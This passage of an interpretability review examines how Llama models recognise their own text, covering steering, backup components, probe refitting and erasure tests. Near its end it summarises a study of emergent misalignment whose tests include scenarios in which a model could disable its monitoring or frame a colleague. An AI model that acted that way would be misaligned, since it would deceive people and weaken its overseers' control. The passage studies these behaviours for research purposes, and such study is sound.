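Steering all tokens moves the model's authorship claims across almost their whole range on both kinds of text. The model ends up claiming everything or nothing, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did when Ackerman and Panickssery steered it. Entropy steering could therefore work by changing the model's willingness to claim a text, whether or not the same direction helps it tell authors apart. Measuring the AUC at several weaker steering strengths would show whether steering also changes its ability to tell authors apart.

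Steering the tokens before the summary is almost as effective. They contain the instructions and no evidence about who wrote the summary, so this too looks more like a change in willingness. G. has a different explanation. About 90% of the steering effect comes from the part of the direction in the subspace for a running average of entropy over earlier tokens. The model might build up this average as it reads and use it in its verdict. On this view, steering would make the context seem more like the model's own writing.

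When only the summary is steered, the model stops claiming even its own summaries. This result looks the most like a loss of recognition, but steering either way produces it. If the direction measured how much a text seemed like "mine", steering one way should have increased the claims. The edit may instead distort the activations until the text no longer resembles anything the Assistant would write. Adding a random vector of the same size to the same tokens would test that.

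G.'s argument that the model relies on several partly redundant features is based on probes tested on 100 individual summaries. The best probe, a running average of surprise at layer 15, had a correlation of magnitude 0.58 with the model's answers, which accounts for about a third of the variation in them.

Redundancy is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The probes G. describes measured entropy and surprise. If the model mainly used some other direction, such as one for its own style, these probes would correlate only moderately with its answers even without any redundancy. A probe trained directly on authorship would be a fairer test. Linear classifiers separate smaller Llama models' own summaries from human ones very well, so such a probe's correlation with the 70B model's answers might be much higher than 0.58.

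### Why the smaller and larger Llama models seem to differ

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity hardly predicted the answers, and steering worked best in the middle layers (14 to 16 of 32). In the 70B model, entropy predicted claims well across personas, and G. places the critical layers among the first 20 to 30 of 80. At face value, these results suggest that the two models recognise their writing in different ways.

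Some of the contrast comes from the measurements. Ackerman and Panickssery correlated perplexity with answers to individual items, while the figure of −0.81 compares averages for whole personas, some of which, such as a pirate, are easy to spot. On individual summaries, the best surprise probe in the 70B model reached 0.58. This is still well above the 0.16 for perplexity in the 8B model, but the difference is much smaller than −0.81 suggests. Perplexity is also a cruder measure, because it depends on how predictable a text is for anyone, whereas the entropy gap subtracts the author's own entropy.

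The layers may differ because the experiments acted on different stages of recognition. The 8B vector came from the last position before the answer, where a model would form its judgment. Most of the effect in the 70B model came from earlier tokens and earlier layers, where a model would collect evidence. Both models could go through both stages. Size probably matters too, since the entropy advantage on a model's own text grows with the number of parameters.

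G. and Lindsey suggest another way to reconcile the results, in which entropy reflects implicit recognition and explicit reports use a separate mechanism. Perplexity then needn't predict what a model says about authorship. But the explicit report they studied was prefill detection, and G. found that an entropy direction controls explicit authorship claims in the same 70B model. The two mechanisms may therefore be separate for prefills but not for texts out of context.

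### What counts as a separate route

A route is a mechanism that can carry authorship information to the model's behaviour on its own. Finding two mechanisms in a model doesn't establish two routes, because one may feed into the other, or the model may need both. If researchers found a record of surprise and an authorship direction, and steering either one changed the answer, at least three arrangements could explain the results.

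| Arrangement | Remove only surprise | Remove only the authorship direction | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise feeds the authorship direction | Recognition lost | Recognition lost | Recognition lost |
| The model needs both | Recognition lost | Recognition lost | Recognition lost |
| Either is enough | Recognition kept | Recognition kept | Recognition lost |

Only the last arrangement has two routes, and steering can't distinguish it from the others. The model could also have a milder kind of redundancy, where it adds up its evidence. If two independent signals each gave a d′ of 1, the best combination would give $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, and removing one would leave 1, so recognition would get worse without disappearing. This is probably closer to what G. means by partly redundant features.

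The famous passages fit the second arrangement better than the third. The model seems to combine two inputs into one judgement, claiming a text only if the text is familiar and there is no sign that someone else wrote it. If an edit removed the model's information about who wrote the famous passages, the model might start to claim them.

G. and Lindsey found yet another kind of separation, between two different behaviours. Surprise affects how confidently the model continues a text, while a comparison with earlier tokens determines whether it reports a prefill. Their experiment gives good reason to expect that erasing the record of surprise would leave prefill detection intact. That doesn't mean the model has a backup way to answer "Did you write this summary?", because a summary in the user's message has no stored intention behind it, except perhaps an expectation the model forms while reading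 the source article.

Even tasks that look alike can depend on different cues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' replies to questions such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They measured whether each model said the text wasn't its own (detection) and whether it returned to its usual preference (resistance). When reasoning against its preference was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions, with no false alarms, and resisted 49%. Across models and conditions, detection accuracy and resistance rate had a correlation of only 0.08.

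Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. An edit that removed information about style could therefore stop a model from saying that a text is foreign, even though the model still resisted its content. Resistance needn't involve recognition at all, since a model may return to its usual preference because that preference is strong.

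Detection alone is closer to the case that matters for erasure. Of the four models that detected insertions better than chance, three were also more likely to detect an insertion when it contradicted a preference. So style and preference can both influence the same verdict. They might do so through one mechanism, because an unusual phrase and an unusual opinion are both surprising. Wang and colleagues studied only behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether the mechanism is shared.

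For texts out of context, the missing experiment is to remove a signal and test whether the model can still recognize its own writing. G. reports adding the entropy direction to activations but not projecting it out. If Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could still separate its own summaries from human ones without that direction, it would have to be using some other signal. If it couldn't, surprise or entropy would be necessary for recognition, and the case for redundancy would be much weaker.

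## How a network can compensate for a removed component

If Llama could still recognise its own writing after an edit removed its authorship direction, there could be three reasons. A parallel route, such as a record of how unexpected the text was, might have been contributing to the answer all along. A dormant backup might have taken over within the same forward pass. Or further training might have rebuilt the ability.

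Researchers can tell the first two apart by removing one component while freezing another at its output from the unedited model.

| Reason for survival | Right after the removal | Output of the other component | With the other component frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel route was already active | Behaviour survives | Stays the same | Behaviour survives |
| A dormant backup takes over | Behaviour survives | Changes | Behaviour disappears |
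| Further training rebuilds the ability | Behaviour disappears, then returns during training | Changes as the parameters change | Depends on what training changed |

The third reason applies only if someone trains the model with the edit in place. The removal experiments below, none of which measured authorship, kept the parameters fixed, so they concern the first two reasons.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

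Researchers first described backup components in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others stop later heads from attending to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name, called "backup name movers", started to do so.

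McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record how much each layer's output directly raises or lowers the score of the model's top answer.
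2. Run it again, replacing one attention layer's output with the output it had produced for a different prompt.
3. Record the direct effects of all the later layers again.
4. Add up the changes to see how much the later layers offset the removal.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss.

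Suppose an attention layer raises the score of "baseball" by 10 points and a later feed-forward layer lowers it by 4. With the attention layer removed, the feed-forward layer has nothing to counteract, so it stops lowering the score and 4 points come back. If another attention layer then adds 3 points, the score falls by 3 instead of 10, and only 3 of the 7 recovered points come from a new contribution. In Chinchilla, the balance between reduced opposition and new contributions shifted with depth, and for removals at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers lowering the score less.

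An earlier explanation for backup components was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would also favor networks that have replacements.

### Looking for backups by removing components together

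A backup that does nothing until it is needed is hard to find in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring components one at a time in the unedited model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate $u$ twice, once by itself and once after removing a known set of components $S$:

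$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(\mathbf{z}_S - \mathbf{z}_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(\mathbf{z}_{\varnothing} - \mathbf{z}_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_M$ is the model's vector of next-token scores when the components in $M$ are missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in that vector. A backup gets a high score because removing it changes the vector much more when $S$ is already missing.

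The researchers tested the method on GPT-2's name task, with the three main name movers as $S$. Removing these heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked these eight above the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the unedited model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC averaged 0.40. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

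Freezing heads gave more direct evidence. With the name movers removed, holding the eight known backups at their earlier outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that the method ranked highest reduced it by 0.90, while holding eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, though that figure was noisy. The backups and the top-ranked heads therefore help preserve the answer by changing their output, not just by continuing to do what they did before.

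The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Repair or a released counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some components oppose the removed one all along, and that removing it releases this opposition, which only looks like repair. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false. One of these was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which Ackerman and Panickssery found the authorship vector. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

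Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal in steps. At a dose $\lambda = 1$, the neurons keep their natural value. At $\lambda = -1$, they take the value they have for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At $\lambda = 0$, they sit halfway between and don't distinguish the two. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

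$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and $\gamma_r$ is the component's response to the core's signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's signal grows.

For one neuron in layer 23 of Llama, the line is about $-0.03 - 0.06\lambda$. The neuron contributes −0.09 in the unedited model, −0.03 when the core's signal is removed and +0.03 when the signal is reversed. It follows the same line throughout, but someone who compared only the first and last values would think it had switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it.

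Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between. Curves fitted these points better, and the response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The results therefore support a smooth response more firmly than a linear one, and a smooth response is enough to provide evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues also partly predicted the strength of the response from the model's parameters, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' proof, which concerns perfectly dormant backups.

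Both papers study GPT-2's name task. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, including five of the seven backups. All seven heads that followed the line were counterweights. The test is small and somewhat fragile. Two of the heads no longer qualified when the researchers left the unedited model out of the fit, and a head already known for suppressing the predicted name had by far the strongest response.

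Gong and colleagues' results fit either account. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 gives only two points, which could lie on a switch or a straight line. They also found that the backups contributed more as more name movers were removed, which fits a standing response better than a single switch. The freezing test shows that the extra contribution matters, however it arises. The papers mostly agree about what happens after a removal but disagree about whether it counts as recruiting a backup. "Dormant" seems too strong for heads that were already contributing 0.57.

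*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that opposition between layers is normal in these networks. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition. When the contribution was removed completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing contribution's direction. This may be repair, or the next layer's response may simply vary linearly with the size of the contribution and change sign before that size reaches zero.

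### Llama correcting itself while steered off topic

Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while steering it towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one example, they asked the model to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

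Repeated attempts were rare. Of 4,877 steered answers, 7.4% contained more than one attempt, and 3.8% ended with a better attempt than the first. In four smaller models, at most 1.2% of answers contained repeated attempts. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained any.

The researchers then looked for features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting 26 such features to zero reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but three-quarters of the repeated attempts remained. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so not all of them are simply detectors of off-topic text.

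Much of the recovery appears to depend on the text the model has already written. An unsteered copy given the start of an off-topic answer restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a comparable set of steered runs, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Because the unsteered copy also restarted, the restart itself can be explained without an internal detector of steering.

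The model's behavior after it corrects itself is harder to explain. While the model was still being steered, its continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no on-topic text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length. The text that followed a real self-correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction might provide a better context than ordinary on-topic text, or the act of correcting might engage other mechanisms in the model.

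### Predictions for an authorship direction

Suppose researchers project an authorship direction out of Llama's activations at one layer. The table uses invented numbers for the gap between the model's average evidence for "mine" on its own texts and on human texts. The direction contributes 2.0 to this gap in every row.

| What the later layers contain | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that compensates | 2.0 | 0 |
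| A counterweight that cancels 40% of the signal | 1.2 | 0 |
| A parallel route that adds 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| A dormant backup that replaces 70% of the signal | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A counterweight makes the loss smaller than the direction's own contribution would suggest, but it can't preserve recognition because it responds to the signal along the direction. Projecting out the direction makes that signal identical for every text. If d′ stays well above zero, the remaining information must come from a parallel route or a backup. If it comes from a backup, some later component should separate the two kinds of text better than it did before the edit, and freezing that component should lower d′. Freezing should make no difference if the information comes from a parallel route.

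Removing only half of the component along the direction would help to identify a counterweight. A counterweight should produce about half the response it gives to full removal, whereas a true switch might not respond until more of the signal was gone.

The size of the response also depends on where zero falls relative to the component's usual values. If the component averages 3 for the model's own texts and 1 for human ones, projecting it out sets it to 0 for both, which is below the human average. For the model's own texts this is a dose of −2, outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found a linear relationship. Setting the component to 2 would give a dose of zero for both.

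The next layer may also compensate. If layer 17 normally cancels part of what layer 16 writes along the authorship direction, an edit after layer 16 will have a smaller effect on later layers than its size suggests. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers cancel some directions almost completely and reinforce others, so researchers would have to measure which happens to the authorship direction. Even if they projected it out at every later layer, a backup component could still use a different direction.

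When Ackerman and Panickssery projected out the authorship direction at layer 16, the model claimed authorship less often. The rest of the network may have partly compensated for the removal, so the direction's own contribution to the claim rate may have been larger than the measured fall.

If the model explains its reasoning before it answers, it has another chance to compensate. It might write down a clue, such as a phrase typical of a chat model, and then use that clue in its verdict. Researchers who measured only the probability of an immediate "Yes" would miss this.

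If the network recovered through further training instead, d′ would be low right after the edit and rise only as training continued. The claim rate could also recover without d′. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. The model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

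## Testing whether recognition is gone

After an edit, a model may claim fewer texts, or answer questions about authorship at random, and still have other ways to recognise its own writing. Researchers who want to conclude that the ability is gone have to look for it wherever it could survive. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, because one clear success is enough to show that some recognition remains:

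1. Measure the AUC of the model's answers as well as its claim rate.
2. Train new probes, both linear and non-linear, on the edited activations.
3. Repeat the probes at later layers and other token positions.
4. Repeat the questions with new types of text, other comparison authors and different wordings.
5. Measure behaviour that needs no answer about authorship, such as the model's entropy on its own text and its preference for that text.
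6. Remove the suspected routes separately and then together.
7. Look for side effects on other abilities and behaviour.
8. Fine-tune the edited model briefly and test it again.

Each score needs two comparisons on the same texts, one with the unedited model and one with a model that received an equally large but irrelevant edit.

### Sensitivity when the model always says no

The AUC works even if an edited model always answers "No", but researchers can also try to move the model's threshold back. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. The higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Telling an edited model that it wrote 80% of the texts might also bring back some "Yes" answers without giving it evidence about any particular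 text. This won't always work, since in the other 24 comparisons the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure they saw.

A score near chance also needs a margin of error. With 250 texts by the model and 250 by others, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.50 runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. That would be narrow enough to show that a model with an original AUC of 0.85 had lost most of its ability to recognize its own texts, but showing the loss of recognition as weak as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on news highlights would take a far larger test.

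### Why researchers have to refit the probe

Researchers often test whether a model uses some information by training a probe, projecting out the probe's direction while the model runs, and measuring how much performance falls. They take a large fall to mean that the model needs the information and no fall to mean that it doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the edit usually leaves the information in place.

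Jiang trained small four-layer networks to read a sequence and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (the Parity task), the combined result of a series of permutations, or how deeply a series of brackets was nested. Some networks were transformers, while others, such as Mamba, pass a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. After projecting out a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the transformer's performance by about a third, yet the new probe was as accurate as the original.

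A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains the same label twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, which still contains the label, so a new probe can read it from the second copy. Even though the label remains, the model fails if its later layers read the first copy, and behaves as before if they read the second.

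LEACE shouldn't fail this way on the data used to fit it, because the difference between the class means points along (1, 1) and so includes both copies. A new probe at layer 16 would show how much of the mean difference Ackerman and Panickssery's projection left in place.

### Erasing the whole subspace

Jiang's alternative is INLP, the older method that projects out one probe direction after another. It continues until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. Jiang then removed all of these directions from the running network and measured the relative loss,

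$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}},$$

which is 1 when the network falls to chance. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four runs. The last two rows are for pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss with the probes' directions | Loss with random directions |
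|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

On Parity and permutations, the small networks had lost at most 4.9% when a single direction was removed, which would have suggested that they hardly used the information. When the whole subspace was removed, nine of the ten networks lost between 78% and 98%. The contrast may be less extreme, because an appendix gives single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity networks.

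Jiang concludes that the networks depend heavily on the information that the probes read. The bracket result is the best evidence for this in the small transformers, because the edit came after the first layer and three layers still had to run. In nearly all the small Parity and permutation networks, the edit came after the last layer, with little left to run except the step that produces the answer. Removing linear information about the answer there would probably ruin the output, just as erasing authorship at Llama's answer position could block its verdict.

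INLP's long series of projections may also remove more than the label. Parity has only two classes, so LEACE would have needed to remove only one direction, where INLP needed 66 to 100. Random subspaces of the same size control for the number of directions, but the directions that probes find may carry more of the network's activity than random ones. In the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 59%, so the table uses 32 for that task.

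Erasure was also incomplete in the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and on Parity a new probe still scored 0.54 for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba, where chance is 0.50. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so erasing authorship from it with INLP would probably take a lot of computation.

One run of the small Mamba on Parity gives reason to be cautious about probes. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. Almost no computation followed the edit, so the probe may have missed information that the output step could read.

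### Random edits that are large enough

As a stricter control for single directions, Jiang selected 200 out of 10,000 random directions, choosing ones along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction (within 20% where possible). Removing these matched directions lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004 across all 32 combinations tested. So where removing a probe's direction did damage, the amount of variance removed couldn't explain it.

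An authorship experiment needs the same kind of control. Researchers could start from high-variance directions, as Laubrock did, and choose those that match the authorship direction. For LEACE, a better control would erase an unrelated binary label, such as article topic, whose classes are about as far apart as the two author groups.

It also helps to check that the authorship direction carries enough variance. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the Parity probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it lowered performance by only 0.02%. That small drop couldn't show that the model didn't need the information, and erasing the larger subspace lowered performance by 89%.

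### Non-linear probes and later layers

A non-linear probe might still succeed where a linear probe performs at chance. In Jiang's unedited networks, small neural-network probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear probes at the main layers tested, though the gap reached 6 points at one early layer. Because those networks were unedited, the results provide little evidence about what remains after linear erasure. In He and colleagues' experiment on photographs, small neural-network probes still predicted the erased attributes well.

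Researchers should try more than one kind of non-linear probe. Jiang cites earlier work in which protecting a representation against one non-linear classifier didn't protect it against another. Researchers should also follow Laubrock in keeping all versions of the same source text on the same side of the split between training and test data, and in checking that shuffling the labels brings the score down to chance.

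As long as the model can read the text, its activations must preserve much of the wording, and a powerful enough classifier could identify the author from that. The classifier's success would show that the evidence still exists, but not that the model's later layers can use it. A small probe, comparable to one feed-forward layer, gives a better idea of what the model could do with the information in its next step.

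The classifiers in *LLM Self-Recognition* could detect authorship at nearly every layer, so a test just after the edit isn't enough. It also isn't safe to test only the layer where a probe scores best. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate after the last of its 12 layers, but removing its direction hurt performance most four layers earlier. In Jiang's small Mamba, probes were perfectly accurate at two consecutive layers, yet removing the direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at one and didn't reduce it at the other.

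At each layer, new probes should cover the text's tokens, the question and the position where the answer forms. The probe and the edit must also act on the same activations. For Pythia's last layer, a standard software option returns activations after a final rescaling, but an edit to the layer's output is applied before that rescaling. A probe trained on the rescaled values would therefore not test exactly the activations that the edit changed.

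### Changing the texts and the question

Researchers should test the edit on some text types and comparison authors that were not in the data used to fit it, because the edit may remove only the cues found in that data. Tests on texts that the same model wrote in character, like G.'s pirate summaries, would show whether an edit changes which style the model classifies as its own.

How the question is asked can matter almost as much as the intervention. When Laubrock compared post-trained models with their base versions, the average absolute change in d′ was 0.43. Putting the question before the text altered that change by 0.30 on average. Only 8 of 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts. If recognition disappears under one prompt, the edit may only have disrupted the model's response to that prompt.

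The two tasks in *AwarenessBench*, naming oneself and grouping texts by author, can help show which ability the model has lost. Each pair of texts has one by the model and one by a human, so replacing the human's text with another chat model's would be a harder test of whether the model knows its own style.

With so many tests, some will look positive by chance. In *Style, Not Self*, correcting for multiple tests reduced the number of above-chance results from four to two. Researchers should choose the main comparison before they see the results and use the others to help explain its result.

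### Behaviour that needs no answer about authorship

To measure the entropy gap, researchers can repeat G. and Lindsey's comparison on the edited model. An edit can make predictions less certain on every text, so they need to check whether the difference in entropy between the model's own texts and the others has changed since before the edit. G. and Lindsey also instructed all five of their models to write and read as a pirate or a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect isn't limited to the Assistant's usual voice.

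Sampling temperature affects this measure. A lower temperature makes a model sample likely tokens more often. When G. and Lindsey lowered it for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, the model's entropy fell as the text went on, while at a temperature of 1 it stayed roughly level. If a model's own texts were sampled at a lower temperature than the comparison texts, they could therefore produce a gap unrelated to authorship.

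An edit may also change how the model writes, and therefore what counts as its own text. Researchers should test the edited model on texts written before and after the edit. The old texts show whether the edit removed an existing ability, and the new ones show whether the model recognises what it writes now.

Barzdukas and colleagues measured self-preference as the average probability that the judge chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the other. Researchers can use this measure with authorship hidden. An edited judge that chose at random would also appear less biased, so researchers also need to check whether it still chooses correctly. If the preference remains, it may reflect a preference for a certain writing style, which doesn't require recognising the author.

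### Removing two routes together

Suppose researchers suspect that a model recognizes authorship by two routes. Route A uses information about style on the text's tokens, and route B uses a record of how surprising those tokens were. The researchers test the model with both routes intact, with only A removed, with only B removed, and with both removed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | AUC | Drop |
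|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.85 | – |
| Without route A | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Without route B | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Without both | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If the two losses added up, removing both routes would lower the AUC by 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, to 0.73. The actual drop is 0.30. Each route apparently makes up for most of the loss of the other, so the drop from removing only one understates how much that route can contribute.

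Adding drops in AUC is only a rough standard, though. If the routes provide independent evidence and the model combines it in the best possible way, the squares of the d′ values add up. The prediction for the model without either route is then

$$d'^2_{\text{neither}} = d'^2_{\text{without A}} + d'^2_{\text{without B}} - d'^2_{\text{intact}} \approx 1.42 + 1.19 - 2.15 = 0.46.$$

This gives a d′ of about 0.68 and, by coincidence, an AUC of about 0.68. Independent evidence could therefore produce a joint drop of 0.17, more than the sum of the single drops, even if neither route substitutes for the other. The invented result of 0.55 still indicates redundancy because it is well below 0.68, but a result of 0.69 would not.

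If the model needed both routes, removing either one would have lowered the AUC to about 0.55. Removing both would also have lowered it by 0.30, but the two single drops would have added up to 0.60.

With 250 texts by the model and 250 by others, chance would typically move the difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops by about 0.04, or less if all four conditions use the same texts. The difference in the example is 0.18. Two edits can also do more general damage than one, so the experiment needs a control with two random edits. It also needs new probes to confirm that each edit removed its target. Even with these checks, the result doesn't show whether a route was always active or took over after the removal. Determining that requires freezing components, as in the experiments on self-repair.

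### What each pattern of results means

| Result after the edit | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| The claim rate falls, but the AUC holds | The edit moved the threshold, and the model can still recognise its writing |
| Answers fall to chance, but new linear probes succeed | The information remains, but it no longer reaches the answer |
| Linear probes fail, but non-linear ones succeed | The linear erasure worked, and later layers might still use what remains |
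| Explicit answers fail, but the entropy gap or self-preference remains | Another route survives, or that behaviour never depended on recognising the author |
| Recognition falls for only one text type or comparison author | The edit removed a cue specific to those texts |
| Everything falls, along with general ability | The edit damaged the model, so the loss can't be attributed to authorship |
| All signs of recognition fall, while general ability and the controls hold | The edit probably removed recognition, at least for texts like those tested |

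### Side effects

A loss of general competence is the easiest side effect to check. Researchers can compare the edited and unedited models' prediction error on ordinary text and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the model is used as a judge, they should also check how well it ranks texts it did not write.

Unrelated yes-or-no questions can reveal a general tendency to answer "No", which may have affected Llama under negative steering. Half the correct answers should be "Yes" and half "No", and some questions should concern the model's identity. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a simple identity test in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, counted how often it correctly named itself or its developer, and grouped similar answers. The original models' answers formed only one or two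 groups. If an edited model claimed many different identities, the edit would have changed more than its judgement of texts.

Their main experiments suggest that self-recognition may also be connected to a model's wider behaviour. The researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful or odd examples makes it behave badly in other areas too. The examples were bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code and unpopular tastes in art. They used GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. They measured misalignment by errors on a truthfulness test, answers to eight open questions, and responses to scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague.

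To strengthen self-recognition, Tagade and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, with the correct answer given. To disrupt it, they used the same format with random answers. They applied each kind of training either before or after the harmful fine-tuning.

When self-recognition training came afterwards, it reduced GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.49 to below 0.1, close to the original model's 0.03. But the benefit was not specific to self-recognition, because training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions worked about as well. On Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four.

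The evidence that self-recognition training has a specific effect is stronger when that training came first. On GPT-4.1, only self-recognition training reduced all four measures of later misalignment. Correct medical or financial advice made Qwen's misalignment worse after it was trained on risky financial advice, while self-recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse in any combination tested. But it wasn't always the most effective, since correct medical advice worked better when Seed was trained on risky financial advice.

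Training with random answers increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected all the GPT-4.1 versions, so Tagade and colleagues couldn't measure them. They take the rejections as a sign of severe misalignment, but a rejection alone doesn't show how severe the misalignment was or what caused it.

They conclude that disrupting a model's recognition of itself destabilises its good behaviour. But the experiments described don't include a control that trains the model on random answers to an unrelated task, which would show whether training on meaningless labels has the same effect. They also measured the disruption only in combination with harmful fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that removing self-recognition would make an otherwise normal model misbehave. Projecting out a direction also differs from their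 intervention because it doesn't train the model to give wrong answers about itself.

Another of their results suggests the opposite. Qwen's standard instructions begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. When the researchers left these instructions out during the harmful fine-tuning, misalignment fell for all three datasets and more than halved for risky financial advice. Weakening one link between the training and the model's identity therefore seems to have protected the model. Because the evidence is mixed, researchers who erase authorship should run the misalignment tests on the edited model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and compare it with a model that received a random edit.

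Misalignment also affects recognition. In all but one of the combinations tested, harmful fine-tuning reduced self-recognition to about chance, although the training did not target that ability. A drop in recognition after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit acted specifically on authorship.

### Does brief fine-tuning bring it back?

The last test is to fine-tune the edited model on a small number of authorship questions, with the edit still in place. The training study in *Represented but misread* provides a template. Laubrock used about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements to teach OLMo 2 to tell AI text from human news. He also trained the model on the same texts with an unrelated question about their subject, and its authorship judgements on the three German collections were then about the same as after training on ordinary conversations alone. Practice at answering questions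 about texts therefore couldn't explain the improvement.

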